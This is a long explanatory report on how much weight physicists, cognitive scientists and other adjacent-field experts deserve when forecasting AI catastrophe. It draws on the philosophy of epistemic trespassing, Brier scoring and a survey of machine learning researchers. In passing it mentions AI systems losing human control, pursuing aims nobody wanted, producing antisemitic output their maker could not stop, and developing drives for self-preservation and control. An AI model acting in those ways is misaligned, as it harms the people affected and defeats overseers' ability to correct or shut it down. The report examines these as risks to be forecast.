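# How much weight adjacent-field experts deserve when forecasting AI risk

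## Who counts as an adjacent expert, and what is being forecast

Forecasting AI risk means putting probabilities and dates on what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do and on the harm it may cause. Public forecasters include researchers who build AI systems, forecasters with measured track records, and well-known scientists and engineers who made their names in other fields, such as physics, psychology or robotics. Many of them give a single number, nicknamed p(doom), for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. The term began as something of an in-joke among AI researchers. It reached a much wider public in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic among people who had just learned that AI researchers calculate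 such odds, at "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher".

Prominent experts from fields with an obvious connection to AI can give readers very different forecasts. In May 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said he had repeated for AI the kind of calculation that the physicist Arthur Compton made before the first nuclear test. He arrived at a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). Two months later the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, put his own figure at "maybe 3%", a thirtieth of Tegmark's.

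If the reader had started at 5%, moving a tenth of the way toward Tegmark's figure would give 13.5%, and moving halfway would give 47.5%. The fraction moved is the weight the reader places on the expert, and it matters more here than the starting point.

AI researchers disagree almost as widely, so turning to them does not settle the matter. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of quotations, lists Yoshua Bengio at around 20%, Geoffrey Hinton above 50% and Dan Hendrycks above 80%. A senior Anthropic researcher gave a figure of more than 10% in September 2026, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, found no empirical basis for weighting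 expertise in AI against expertise in forecasting. A physicist or a psychologist may have neither kind of expertise.

### Adjacent experts and AI researchers

An adjacent-field expert is a recognised expert in a field that bears on AI, such as physics, cognitive science or systems engineering, who has not done research on building the AI systems in question. An AI researcher is someone whose research is on building or studying AI systems. Eminence is standing in one's own field, usually shown by prizes, posts and citations. It is different from forecasting accuracy, since prize committees reward discoveries without checking whether the winner's predictions came true.

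A field can bear on whether machines more intelligent than people are possible without bearing on when they will arrive. In a Guardian interview that MIT News excerpted, Tegmark said that "from my perspective as a physicist" intelligence is a kind of information processing, and that no law of physics prevents people from building machines more intelligent than themselves. Physics supports that claim, but someone could accept it and still expect such machines in 2030, in 2300 or never.

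Several well-known people sit awkwardly across the definitions:

- Geoffrey Hinton has a degree in psychology and a Nobel Prize in physics, but he is an AI researcher, because his life's work is on neural networks, the layered learning systems behind current AI. (On the future of radiology, which he also forecast, he was an outsider.)
- Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former head of MIT's AI laboratory, is an AI researcher on the subject of robots and an adjacent expert on large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, so his dated predictions need sorting by subject.
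- Jared Kaplan did his doctorate in theoretical physics under Nima Arkani-Hamed and went on to co-found Anthropic, as the physics blog post 4gravitons' *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* (2026) recounts; his research on how AI models improve with scale makes him an AI researcher.
- Tegmark made his name in cosmology, but his MIT group now uses physics and information theory to make neural networks more understandable, by his own account to the Future of Life Institute, so he fits both definitions.

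As a working rule, this report classifies forecasters by the research they had done, by the date of the forecast, on the systems it was about, and not by their degrees or prizes. Tegmark therefore counts as an AI researcher on questions about what goes on inside neural networks, and as a physicist where he argues from physics.

Under this rule, when physicists move into AI, their later forecasts count as those of AI researchers. Physicists who become fascinated by AI early and are good at it tend to switch, as Kaplan did, so the adjacent group consists of the people who stayed in their fields. If the switchers were better informed, the group's record will look worse than that of physicists in general. Switching also brings a financial interest. The 4gravitons post raises but does not settle the question of whether Kaplan believes what he says about AI replacing theorists or is promoting his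 company. Adjacent experts often have less money at stake, although some have books and companies of their own.

### Four questions inside "AI risk"

A probability of AI catastrophe combines answers to at least four questions, and few people know much about all of them.

- Capability: what will AI systems be able to do, and when?
- Deployment: how fast and how widely will people use them?
- Failure: how likely are the systems to malfunction, or to pursue aims that nobody wanted?
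- Severity: how bad would the result be?

People often confuse forecasts of what AI will be able to do with forecasts of when it will be widely used. Sarma and colleagues observe that computer scientists usually forecast when a system with some ability will first exist, perhaps inside one company, while economists usually forecast when the economy will show the effects. A researcher who predicts general AI (roughly, a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. AI researchers' own forecasts show a similar gap. In a large 2023 survey, they gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap reflects the time it takes to put machines to work, and some is probably due to wording, since Sarma and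 colleagues also report that framing alone can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years.

History gives mixed evidence about deployment. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity gains appeared across the sector, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, though probably fewer than one person in ten does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. An engineer who has spent years getting machines through certification, or a historian of electrification, may know more about deployment than someone who trains neural networks.

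On failure, Bengio and colleagues distinguish malfunctions (from unreliability to loss of control), malicious use, and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. Malicious use fits the four questions imperfectly because the system may work exactly as its owner intended, and the problem is who deployed it and for what purpose.

Marcus's 3% is an example. In May 2025 he thought extinction "vanishingly unlikely", but he changed his mind in July because of the conduct of Elon Musk, whose company xAI had released a model, Grok 4, that produced antisemitic output the company could not stop. The factors Marcus thinks could lead to disaster include global political influence, devoted followers, military contracts and a taste for risk, and hardly any of these fall within cognitive science. A reader who respects Marcus's work on the mind has some reason to listen when he says, in the same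 essay, that Grok is a long way from general AI, but much less reason to defer to him on how Musk will behave.

Forecasting severity requires yet another kind of knowledge. In an earlier essay, *p(doom)*, Marcus distinguishes extinction from catastrophe, which he defines as an incident that kills one percent or more of the population. He finds catastrophe easy to imagine, but he finds extinction hard to imagine even as a deliberate project, because it would require killing people everywhere on earth. The relevant experts on severity would be people who study epidemics, food supply or nuclear war.

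When each answer is conditional on the ones before it, the probabilities multiply:

P(catastrophe) = P(capable systems by some date) × P(wide use, given capability) × P(serious failure, given wide use) × P(catastrophic result, given failure)

Anna and Ben are two imaginary experts. Anna's answers, in that order, are 0.9, 0.9, 0.25 and 0.5, and Ben's are 0.25, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. Both products are about 0.10, so both would give a forecast of ten percent. But Anna thinks powerful systems are nearly certain and usually manageable, while Ben thinks they are unlikely to arrive in time but very dangerous if they do. A striking new model should therefore change Ben's forecast a lot and Anna's hardly at all.

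The formula also helps interpret Tegmark's 90%. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* quotes him defining the "Compton constant" as the probability "that we will lose control" of a superintelligence, in a call for the companies building one to calculate it. The 90% is therefore conditional on somebody building a superintelligence. If the chance of that is 50%, the unconditional probability is 45%, which is the number to compare with an unconditional figure such as Marcus's. That 45% is still the probability of losing control, which doesn't necessarily mean extinction.

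Splitting the question lets forecasters put each part to the people who know about it. In a comment under Marcus's earlier essay, Aryeh Englander, who was writing a dissertation on estimating these risks, proposed giving machine learning researchers more weight on machine learning and economists more weight on economics. He added that he had not seen this done much, and that it is hard to divide the problem well or to be sure nothing is left out. The omissions can be large. Marcus worries more about mediocre AI in the wrong place, such as a language model running military strategy, than about superintelligence, and anyone who reads "capable systems" as "general AI" will miss that risk. *AI Survival Stories* (2026) divides the problem differently, classifying the ways humanity might survive and deriving rough estimates of the probability of doom from them.

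Splitting the forecast into parts does not by itself resolve one objection to giving a single number. The If Anyone Builds It page points out that one person may give a high probability because nothing could prevent the disaster, and another because people could prevent it but will not. It favors giving several probabilities, each assuming a different response by society. This seems right, and it also bears on expertise, because physicists and AI researchers have no special standing to predict what governments will do.

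The four questions differ greatly in how much evidence there is to check forecasts against. Some capability forecasts can be checked every month, and deployment forecasts can be compared with sales figures and usage counts. Small-scale failures have also been documented. But nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction, because it has not happened, and a good track record on capability is at best indirect evidence of skill at forecasting severity.

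### How to score a forecast

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 90% likely, about nine in ten of them happen. Checking calibration requires many forecasts from the same person.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For each question, write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, square it, and average over all the questions:

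Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for someone who knows nothing. Squaring penalizes confident errors heavily, so the failed 90% forecast scores more than three times as high as a 50% forecast.

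Over many questions, forecasters also get the best (lowest) average score by stating the probabilities they believe. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 90% can expect an average score of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Saying 100% would raise the expected score to 0.10, and saying 70% would raise it to 0.13.

Forecasters need to be well calibrated and able to tell likely events from unlikely ones, and the Brier score measures both. If three events in ten happen, a forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would get by saying 50% every time. A forecaster who says 90% for the three that happen and 10% for the seven that don't is slightly underconfident but scores 0.01.

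One forecast is very little evidence of a forecaster's skill. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance will still get a Brier score of 0.81 (lower is better) one time in ten. Scores are almost useless for judging forecasts of extinction. If one person gives extinction by 2050 a 3% chance, another gives it 10%, and it doesn't happen, their scores are 0.0009 and 0.01, so the first person does better. But if the true risk had been 10%, the first person would still have done better nine times out of ten, and in the remaining case nobody would be alive to compare the scores.

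General AI poses a milder version of the same problem. Sarma and colleagues note that there are no resolved forecasts of its arrival to judge anyone by. They also note that forecasters who are well calibrated on short-term, well-specified questions, such as whether a model will score above 90% on a given test by a given year, may not be well calibrated on vague, long-term ones.

### Predictions that nobody set up for scoring

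Forecasting tournaments set each question's wording, deadline and judge in advance. Public predictions about AI mostly come from interviews, essays and social media posts, and they tend to have a few recognisable flaws as data.

One problem is that terms such as "p(doom)" are vague. In 2023 the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI being built, and a 46% probability that humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" by then. A newspaper could report either figure as his p(doom). Hinton has two figures for a different reason. A copy of Wikipedia's list of such estimates on Sizzltek gives more than 50% as his independent impression and 10–20% as his all-things-considered view. If the lower figure already accounts for other people's views, averaging it with their estimates counts those views twice.

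Some forecasts also lack a date or a definite probability. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, gave a p(doom) of 50% in 2024 over "an undefined time period", so the absence of doom can never count against his forecast. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in the same year that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", which gives a date but no probability, and "could" is compatible with any outcome. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind was candid about his uncertainty when asked in 2011 about the chance of extinction from badly built AI. He replied "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate, so there is no definite forecast to score.

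Forecasts should also be judged on what they originally predicted. MMLU, an exam for language models across 57 subjects, came out in 2020, when the model GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts around 90%. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4%, so anyone who predicted in 2020 that no model would come near the experts on this test within five years was wrong. That person could object that the models had seen the questions in training, and might have a point, since researchers found that GPT-4 could correctly guess missing answer options in MMLU 57% of the time, but the prediction was about the score. Forecasters can still revise their estimates openly, as Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, did in late 2025 when he moved his estimate for general AI from about 2027 to about 2030. The later estimate is a new forecast and should be scored separately from the earlier one, which still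 counts.

Selection is harder to spot because each item in a selected list may be accurate. Everyone quoted on the If Anyone Builds It page had signed a public statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Their figures are far higher than those in a broader 2023 survey of AI researchers. According to the same Wikipedia copy, the survey's median was 5% and its mean 14.4% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within a century. People also remember old predictions selectively. Marcus reminds his readers of the onlookers who could not imagine heavier-than-air flight or nuclear weapons, who are famous because they were wrong. To know how often sceptics are wrong, we would also have to count the little-known ones who doubted machines that never worked.

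To judge an old prediction fairly, we therefore need to record five things: the original wording rather than a later paraphrase, the date, what would have counted as wrong based on the wording alone, the outcome as of late 2026, and, only then, the verdict. Four statements from 2024 and 2025 serve as examples.

| Original wording | Date | What would count as wrong | Outcome, late 2026 | Verdict |
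|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostaque: "My P(doom) is 50%" | 2024 | Nothing, as there is no deadline | None possible | Cannot be scored |
| Marcus: "I am at maybe 3% now" | July 2025 | Nothing, as there is no deadline | None possible | Cannot be scored |
| Marcus: chance of Musk's "billion robots out this decade is near zero" | July 2025 | A billion robots before the decade ends | Deadline ahead | Not yet due |
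| Anthropic: "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | March 2025 | No system that fits the company's own description by spring 2027 | Window still open | Not yet due |

A statement marked "Cannot be scored" counts neither for nor against the person who made it, so a long career of such statements adds nothing to a track record, even if newspapers quoted them often. The two rows from Marcus come from the same essay, a few lines apart. Only the one about robots, a passing remark, can be tested at the end of the decade.

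## The argument against judging outside one's field

When nobody can score a forecast, readers tend to judge it by who made it, and a Nobel Prize counts for a lot. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne thinks it often should not. His paper *Epistemic Trespassing* (*Mind*, 2019) concerns experts who pass judgment in another field where they lack competence. One of them is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer and a cure for colds. When medical researchers ran studies and found no such benefits, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science.

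Pauling's trespass is easy to recognize because chemistry and medicine are visibly different subjects. Ballantyne worries more about ordinary researchers who trespass without noticing, because their question requires knowledge from a field they have never studied. He objects to outsiders holding confident opinions about the answers to such questions, though not to their investigating them. A published probability of AI catastrophe is often such an opinion.

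### Fields, experts and hybridized questions

Ballantyne uses "field" to mean a set of questions, which can be much narrower than a university discipline. How language models improve with size could be one field, and how regulators respond to industrial accidents could be another. An expert in a field at a given time has enough of the relevant evidence to answer the field's questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well.

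This definition doesn't depend on prizes or posts. Ballantyne remarks that when we call people experts on a whole discipline, we are usually describing their social standing. Experts also don't have to be right. Newton was wrong about a good deal, but he was an expert on the physics of his day. By the same reasoning, a physicist who correctly guesses the year general AI will arrive has still trespassed if they lacked the evidence or skills to work it out.

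Answering a hybridized question takes evidence, skills or both from two or more fields. Ballantyne's example is the question of what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which involves palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. *On epistemic trespassing and intellectual modesty*, a LessWrong forum post summarizing Ballantyne's paper, adds the question of how to move America's electricity grids to renewable energy. An infrastructure engineer would know far more about this than most people but would still lack the climatology.

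Questions can also become hybridized over time. From the 1950s to the 1980s, philosophers treated free will as a conceptual problem and tested their principles with thought experiments. Then neuroscientists and psychologists contributed evidence about what happens in the brain before a choice. Philosophers who had been well qualified to answer the question now lacked some of the knowledge it required, though their skill in philosophy had not declined. AI researchers may be in a similar position. While AI systems stayed in the laboratory, someone who understood the technology understood most of their effects. Now that hundreds of millions of people use them every week, the effects also depend on how those people, their employers and their governments behave.

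An expert can fall short on a hybridized question in three ways, illustrated here with AI:

- No evidence and no skills: a cosmologist has not followed research on AI systems and could not evaluate the experiments.
- Skills but no evidence: a statistician could evaluate the experiments but has not seen the results.
- Evidence but no skills: a historian has read the papers but cannot tell which experiments were sound.

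### Why trespassing is a reason for doubt

Ballantyne imagines a trespasser who notices what has happened and thinks it through. The reasoning has five steps:

1. The expert has accepted some answer to a question and knows that the question is hybridized.
2. Another field has relevant evidence or skills, and the expert has good reason to think that he or she is at best a novice there.
3. The expert therefore reached the answer without some of the relevant evidence or skills.
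4. That is not a reliable or responsible way to answer such a question.
5. The expert therefore has a reason to be less confident, unless there is also a reason to accept a defence, meaning some fact which shows that the judgment broke no rule of good reasoning.

Step 4 needs the most support, because nobody has all the evidence about anything. Ballantyne considers a mechanic who knows two reliable tests for an engine fault, one taking five minutes and the other several hours. If the quick test finds no fault, the mechanic can sensibly skip the long one. Ballantyne argues that a physicist can't skip economics in the same way, because the mechanic has reason to think the quick test is enough, whereas someone who recognises a question as hybridized has reason to doubt that one field's methods are enough. This reply depends heavily on what counts as "hybridized". Two fields may both bear on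 a question even though one of them supplies nearly everything that matters, and then an expert in that field is more like the mechanic. We should ask how much the missing knowledge could change the answer before accusing a forecaster of trespassing.

The discovery that one has trespassed is what philosophers call higher-order evidence, meaning that it concerns how somebody arrived at a belief and does not bear directly on whether the belief is true. Suppose a reader starts with a 5% estimate of some disaster, raises it after hearing a physicist say 90%, and then learns that the physicist was trespassing. The reader should move back toward 5%, but not below it, since a badly founded forecast of disaster is not evidence of safety.

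### The three defences

Trespassers can admit that they are outside their field and still claim to have done nothing wrong. Ballantyne examines three such defenses and thinks each rarely succeeds.

One defence of judging outside one's field is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. Ballantyne sees nothing wrong with ignoring astrologers, although they have skills he lacks, because he does not think those skills are a reliable way of finding anything out. The defence also works if the other field's evidence could only support the trespasser's view. In the LessWrong summary's example, a currency expert doubts that Bitcoin will spread, because its transactions are slow. The expert need not study Bitcoin's energy use, which could only make adoption less likely.

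But the evidence in most interdisciplinary debates is mixed, and researchers are quick to dismiss work they don't do themselves. Ballantyne says he has lost count of the philosophers who have told him that a central problem in his speciality was a waste of time. A commenter on the LessWrong summary objected that even the astrology example persuades only people who already think astrology is empty. Someone could dismiss religion or critical theory in the same way after reading almost none of it.

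This defence is common in arguments about AI. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes a 2015 interview in which the computer scientist Michael Littman said it was futile to study the safety of general AI seriously without understanding general AI. He compared it to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. If he was right, AI researchers could ignore the safety literature without trespassing. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that the field has produced a significant number of publications. This is a weak answer, because fields without real expertise, such as astrology, also produce publications. Their better answer is that AI systems are already in use, so researchers can study safety and capability together. That was less true in 2015, so Littman's defence is much weaker now than when he made it.

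Another defence is that the trespasser's own evidence settles the matter. Ballantyne asks why, then, the debate continues. Anyone who claims to have conclusive evidence on a contested question should be able to explain why others working on it remain unconvinced. The defence is most likely to work on narrow questions. Physics may well be enough to establish Tegmark's claim that no law of physics prevents people from building machines more intelligent than themselves, but it is not enough to establish that such machines would escape human control.

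Ballantyne expects that trespassers will most often claim that their skills transfer. Richard Dawkins, the evolutionary biologist, has written that he cannot see what expertise philosophers of religion could have that scientists lack. Even if scientific skills do transfer to arguments about God, Dawkins would still need to know the arguments, because transfer supplies skills and not evidence. Ballantyne also doubts that trespassers can know that their skills have transferred. They have no track record in the new field, and they often lack the background knowledge that general habits of good thinking depend on. "Consider alternative explanations" is sound advice, but someone new to a subject may not know what the alternatives are. If a classical pianist claimed to play jazz like Oscar Peterson without having studied it, we would ask to hear some. (Ballantyne supports his doubts with experiments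 on transfer, which the next section covers.)

In *Mind the guardrails*, Neil Levy and R. Varley argue that trespassers, people who judge questions outside their own field, have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they think trespassers almost always lack a sense of whom to take seriously and how cautious to be when disagreeing with those people. That sense comes from long experience in a field and is hard to get from reading. A newcomer to AI can read every paper on a method and still not know which results the specialists privately distrust.

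### What trespassers can do instead

Ballantyne's most demanding remedy is to learn the other field. When scientists announced that free will was an illusion, the philosopher Alfred Mele learned enough of the science to judge what it implied. Ballantyne says that few others on either side have done the same. Physicists who retrain as AI researchers have done this for part of the AI question, but their retraining doesn't cover other parts, such as epidemics or elections.

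A quicker remedy is to give confident answers only to narrower questions within one's own field. A philosopher can ask whether freedom is compatible with determinism rather than whether people are free. AI risk can likewise be split into questions about capability, deployment, failure and severity. Ballantyne warns, however, that the narrower questions can also draw on several fields. Even the question about determinism involves the philosophy of scientific laws and experiments on people's intuitions. Similarly, when AI will reach a given level of ability depends partly on investment and electricity supply, so it isn't purely a question for computer scientists.

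Experts can also make conditional claims about what follows if another field establishes something. Tegmark's 90%, for example, assumes that somebody builds a superintelligence. Ballantyne treats conditional claims as belonging to the expert's own field, but this seems too generous when the second half of the claim is itself hybridized. Even if we assume that a superintelligence exists, whether people would lose control of it still depends on how it works, what safeguards its builders use and how they behave under competition.

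The last remedy is to work with people from the other field. A trespasser has what Ballantyne calls an "easement", a right of way across someone else's land, when a colleague in that field has tested an answer and found it plausible. He admits that choosing the colleague is a problem, because an outsider may not be able to tell whether a collaborator's views are representative of the field or whether other well-qualified people there disagree.

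### Authority and neighbouring fields

Ballantyne's principle applies to experts who recognise that they are trespassing. Pauling apparently never did, and something still seems to have gone wrong. Joshua DiPaolo argues that a good account of trespassing should cover people like Pauling. In *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?* (2021), he argues that trespassers wrong their audience because they abuse their authority as experts and neglect how vulnerable novices are. Pauling's audience had good reason to trust him about chemistry but no means of checking his claims about vitamins.

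On this account, the setting matters as well as the content. A physicist who gives an estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe to colleagues who can argue back takes less advantage of the audience than one who gives the same estimate on television. Adding a disclaimer may not be enough. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that expert witnesses must avoid trespassing in court, and that they can't do so just by saying they are not speaking as experts. Newspaper readers lack one protection that jurors have, a judge who can exclude testimony, and a headline may mention an expert's Nobel Prize but omit the disclaimer.

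DiPaolo (2021), in *I’m, like, a very smart person*, also offers an explanation of why people trespass on other fields. It extends psychologists' work on moral self-licensing, in which people who have behaved well feel freer to behave badly afterwards. In an intellectual version, past success would make people feel entitled to be careless. If so, eminent people may trespass more readily than obscure ones.

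DiPaolo's account explains better than Ballantyne's how Pauling wronged the public, but it is less useful for estimating a probability, because an outsider who is careful about the limits of their authority can be just as mistaken as one who abuses it.

The philosopher and clinical ethicist Jamie Watson objected in 2022 that much boundary crossing isn't trespassing. Suppose a hematologist (blood specialist) in charge of a patient's care asks an oncologist (cancer specialist) for advice. The oncologist recommends a bone marrow transplant, but the hematologist rejects the advice because she knows that transplant patients need good nutrition and that this patient cannot absorb enough food. Most people would call this good medicine, even though the hematologist has overruled a cancer specialist about cancer treatment.

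None of Ballantyne's three defences covers the hematologist's case. Oncology is obviously relevant, hematology alone doesn't settle what to do, and the hematologist has not become an oncologist. Watson's explanation is that the two specialists share a framework for thinking about patients, and the hematologist can see the patient's whole condition. Watson thinks Ballantyne pictures fields as ranches in a Western, where any stranger is a threat until proved otherwise. Watson compares many fields instead to neighbouring farms whose owners know each other's work. Specialists in a neighbouring field have authority only where the two fields overlap on the problem at hand. For example, a hospital lawyer who has helped to write policy on brain death can speak about its definition, but not about ventilator settings.

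Asking whether adjacent-field experts have the expertise a claim requires is a better test than asking whether they have left their field, because it applies to each claim separately. A physicist who works with large datasets uses many of the same statistical methods as AI researchers. That physicist may be right that someone has drawn a trend line through too few points, but shares no particular expertise with people who study how governments handle emergencies.

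Watson's reply is less reassuring when applied to AI catastrophe as a whole. Doctors have had decades to learn what each speciality can contribute, and they usually find out soon whether the patient has recovered. AI risk has no equivalent of the attending physician, who sees the whole case. Watson also concedes that consulting experts from several neighbouring fields is of limited help when a problem is new, as with Covid in 2020, when virologists did not yet know how the virus spread. Machines more capable than people would be a much newer kind of problem than another coronavirus.

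### Who draws the boundaries

The economics writer Noah Smith asks who gets to say that someone is trespassing. In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, he takes up Ballantyne's example of Dawkins, whose main work for at least a decade had been writing about religion. Ballantyne reports that philosophers of religion think Dawkins attacks straw men. Smith wants to know why the subject belongs to those philosophers, and not to the clergy or to sociologists. (Several commenters told him that many scholars of religious studies regard the philosophers as the trespassers.)

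Smith uses the term "epistemic squatting" for a group that occupies a subject, certifies its own members as experts and uses social pressure to keep critics out. His examples are string theorists who repeatedly promised that their theory would become testable, and the "freshwater" school of macroeconomists, whose models he thinks bore little resemblance to reality. He says the scholars who exposed the problem in both cases came mostly from adjacent fields, and succeeded because they took their criticisms to the public.

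Ballantyne partly answers this by defining expertise as having the relevant evidence and skill. Squatters are not experts in this sense, and outsiders who can show that the field is unsound may ignore them. But somebody has to judge who has the evidence and skill, and outsiders usually have to take the insiders' word for it. The same problem arises in AI safety. Roman Yampolskiy's earlier survey, *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), classifies many sceptics as "Non-Experts" and puts established AI researchers who don't work on safety under "Wrong Experts". Yampolskiy is himself a safety researcher, so he is judging who counts as an expert in his own field. His classification may still be right, but a sceptic who thinks the field has little real knowledge won't accept it on his authority.

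Smith also complains that Ballantyne counts the harms of trespassing and ignores the benefits. Outsiders can bring new ideas. In one study that Smith cites, business researchers asked roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to overcome workers' reluctance to wear uncomfortable safety gear, and each group was better at finding novel solutions for the other groups' fields than for its own. Outsiders can force incumbents to improve, as Nate Silver did when he moved from baseball statistics to election forecasting. They can also break a false consensus. Early in the Covid pandemic, the writer Zeynep Tufekci argued against official guidance on masks, and the authorities later agreed with her.

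These are good reasons to let outsiders speak but weaker reasons to believe their forecasts. People can try a carpenter's idea for a better safety harness and discard it if it fails, and they could compare Silver's forecasts with election results every couple of years. They can't check a probability of AI catastrophe this way, so they have to take it largely on trust. Smith's list of successes also doesn't show how often outsiders are right, and he acknowledges that plenty of cranks strayed into epidemiology alongside Tufekci. For AI, the most important part of his case is the value of outsiders' arguments. If a cognitive scientist points out a flaw in an AI test, AI researchers can check whether it is there, whatever the critic's credentials.

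### AI researchers trespass too

Ballantyne's argument applies to anyone who forecasts AI catastrophe alone, including AI researchers as well as physicists, because the question is highly hybridized. AI researchers know most about capability and have part of what they need to judge failure, but deployment and severity depend largely on other subjects. An AI researcher who gives a single figure for the chance of human extinction is therefore trespassing on several fields, as is an economist or physicist who does the same. The same is true of a generalist forecaster, who may be an expert in none of the subjects involved.

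Severin Field tested part of this claim in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 people with experience of machine learning or AI safety. He asked how familiar they were with technical terms and what they thought about risk. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academic researchers and a sixth worked in industry. Only about ten were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study.

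Participants rated how well they knew eight terms, four from machine learning and four from the AI safety literature, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The table gives the share who had never heard of each term or had only heard of it.

| Term | Meaning | All participants | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning algorithms | Methods by which computers learn from data | 0% | 0% |
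| Logistic regression | A basic method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes | 2% | 0% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | A way of mapping how many uncertain quantities depend on each other | 41% | 44% |
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 30% |
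| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as self-preservation | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |

Many people who are good at machine learning evidently do not know the vocabulary of AI safety. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but in its results 21% is the share who knew the term well or fairly well.) The safety researchers were less familiar with the machine learning terms, especially the harder ones, though this gap was smaller. Both groups therefore seem to lack the full set of skills and evidence, as Ballantyne would expect.

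The test is rough because people can know an idea without knowing its name. Most participants were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what the term means. About two in five were unfamiliar with each of the two harder machine learning terms, so it is fairly normal not to know a specialist term even within one's own discipline.

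Field also found that people who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Among participants familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Participants also rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, with 5 meaning strong agreement. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

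The evidence for that explanation is weak. In his conclusion, Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, but the correlations he reports between knowing the safety terms and rejecting sceptical statements run from about −0.1 to −0.3. At −0.3, differences in familiarity account for about 9% of the variation in opinion. Only about 25 people knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, so the 15% of them who thought we could always turn AI off were about four people. The ten or so safety researchers, who knew the terms and were worried, may explain part of the pattern. Concern may also lead to familiarity, because people who worry about AI have a reason to read about it.

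In an experiment within the survey, Field had participants read one of four short passages, then rate some of the same statements again. Three passages warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article used for comparison. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to show that the reading had an effect. The passages took less than five minutes to read, which is too little time to learn a literature, and only 87 participants reached the final part of the survey. Still, if unfamiliarity with the arguments were the main reason for scepticism, one might have expected a clearer change.

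In an appendix, Field reports that participants who knew more about Markov random fields, one of the hard machine learning terms, were more likely to agree that general AI is too far away to be worth worrying about. (Field defined general AI as systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.) The correlation was 0.28, about as strong as the links between safety knowledge and concern. Ballantyne's argument gives both groups a reason to be less sure of themselves, since sceptics tended to know less about safety research and worriers tended to know less about Markov random fields.

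### How much less confidence, and in whom

Ballantyne explicitly leaves open how far trespassers should lower their confidence, which is most of what a reader of forecasts needs to know. In the earlier example, a reader at 5% who heard a forecast of 90% moved to 13.5% or 47.5%, depending on how much weight they gave it. Someone who had planned to accept the 90% outright could choose either figure and truthfully say they had taken trespassing into account.

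If everyone is judging outside their field, discounting everyone's forecasts equally also gives no reason to prefer one expert over another. Suppose a reader starts at 5%, hears Tegmark's 90% and Marcus's 3%, treats them as answers to the same question, and averages them to get 46.5%. Moving halfway toward that average gives about 26%, while moving only a quarter of the way gives about 15%. The discount keeps the reader closer to 5% without favouring either expert. That starting point may be no better founded than the forecasts, since the reader is probably not an expert in any of the relevant fields.

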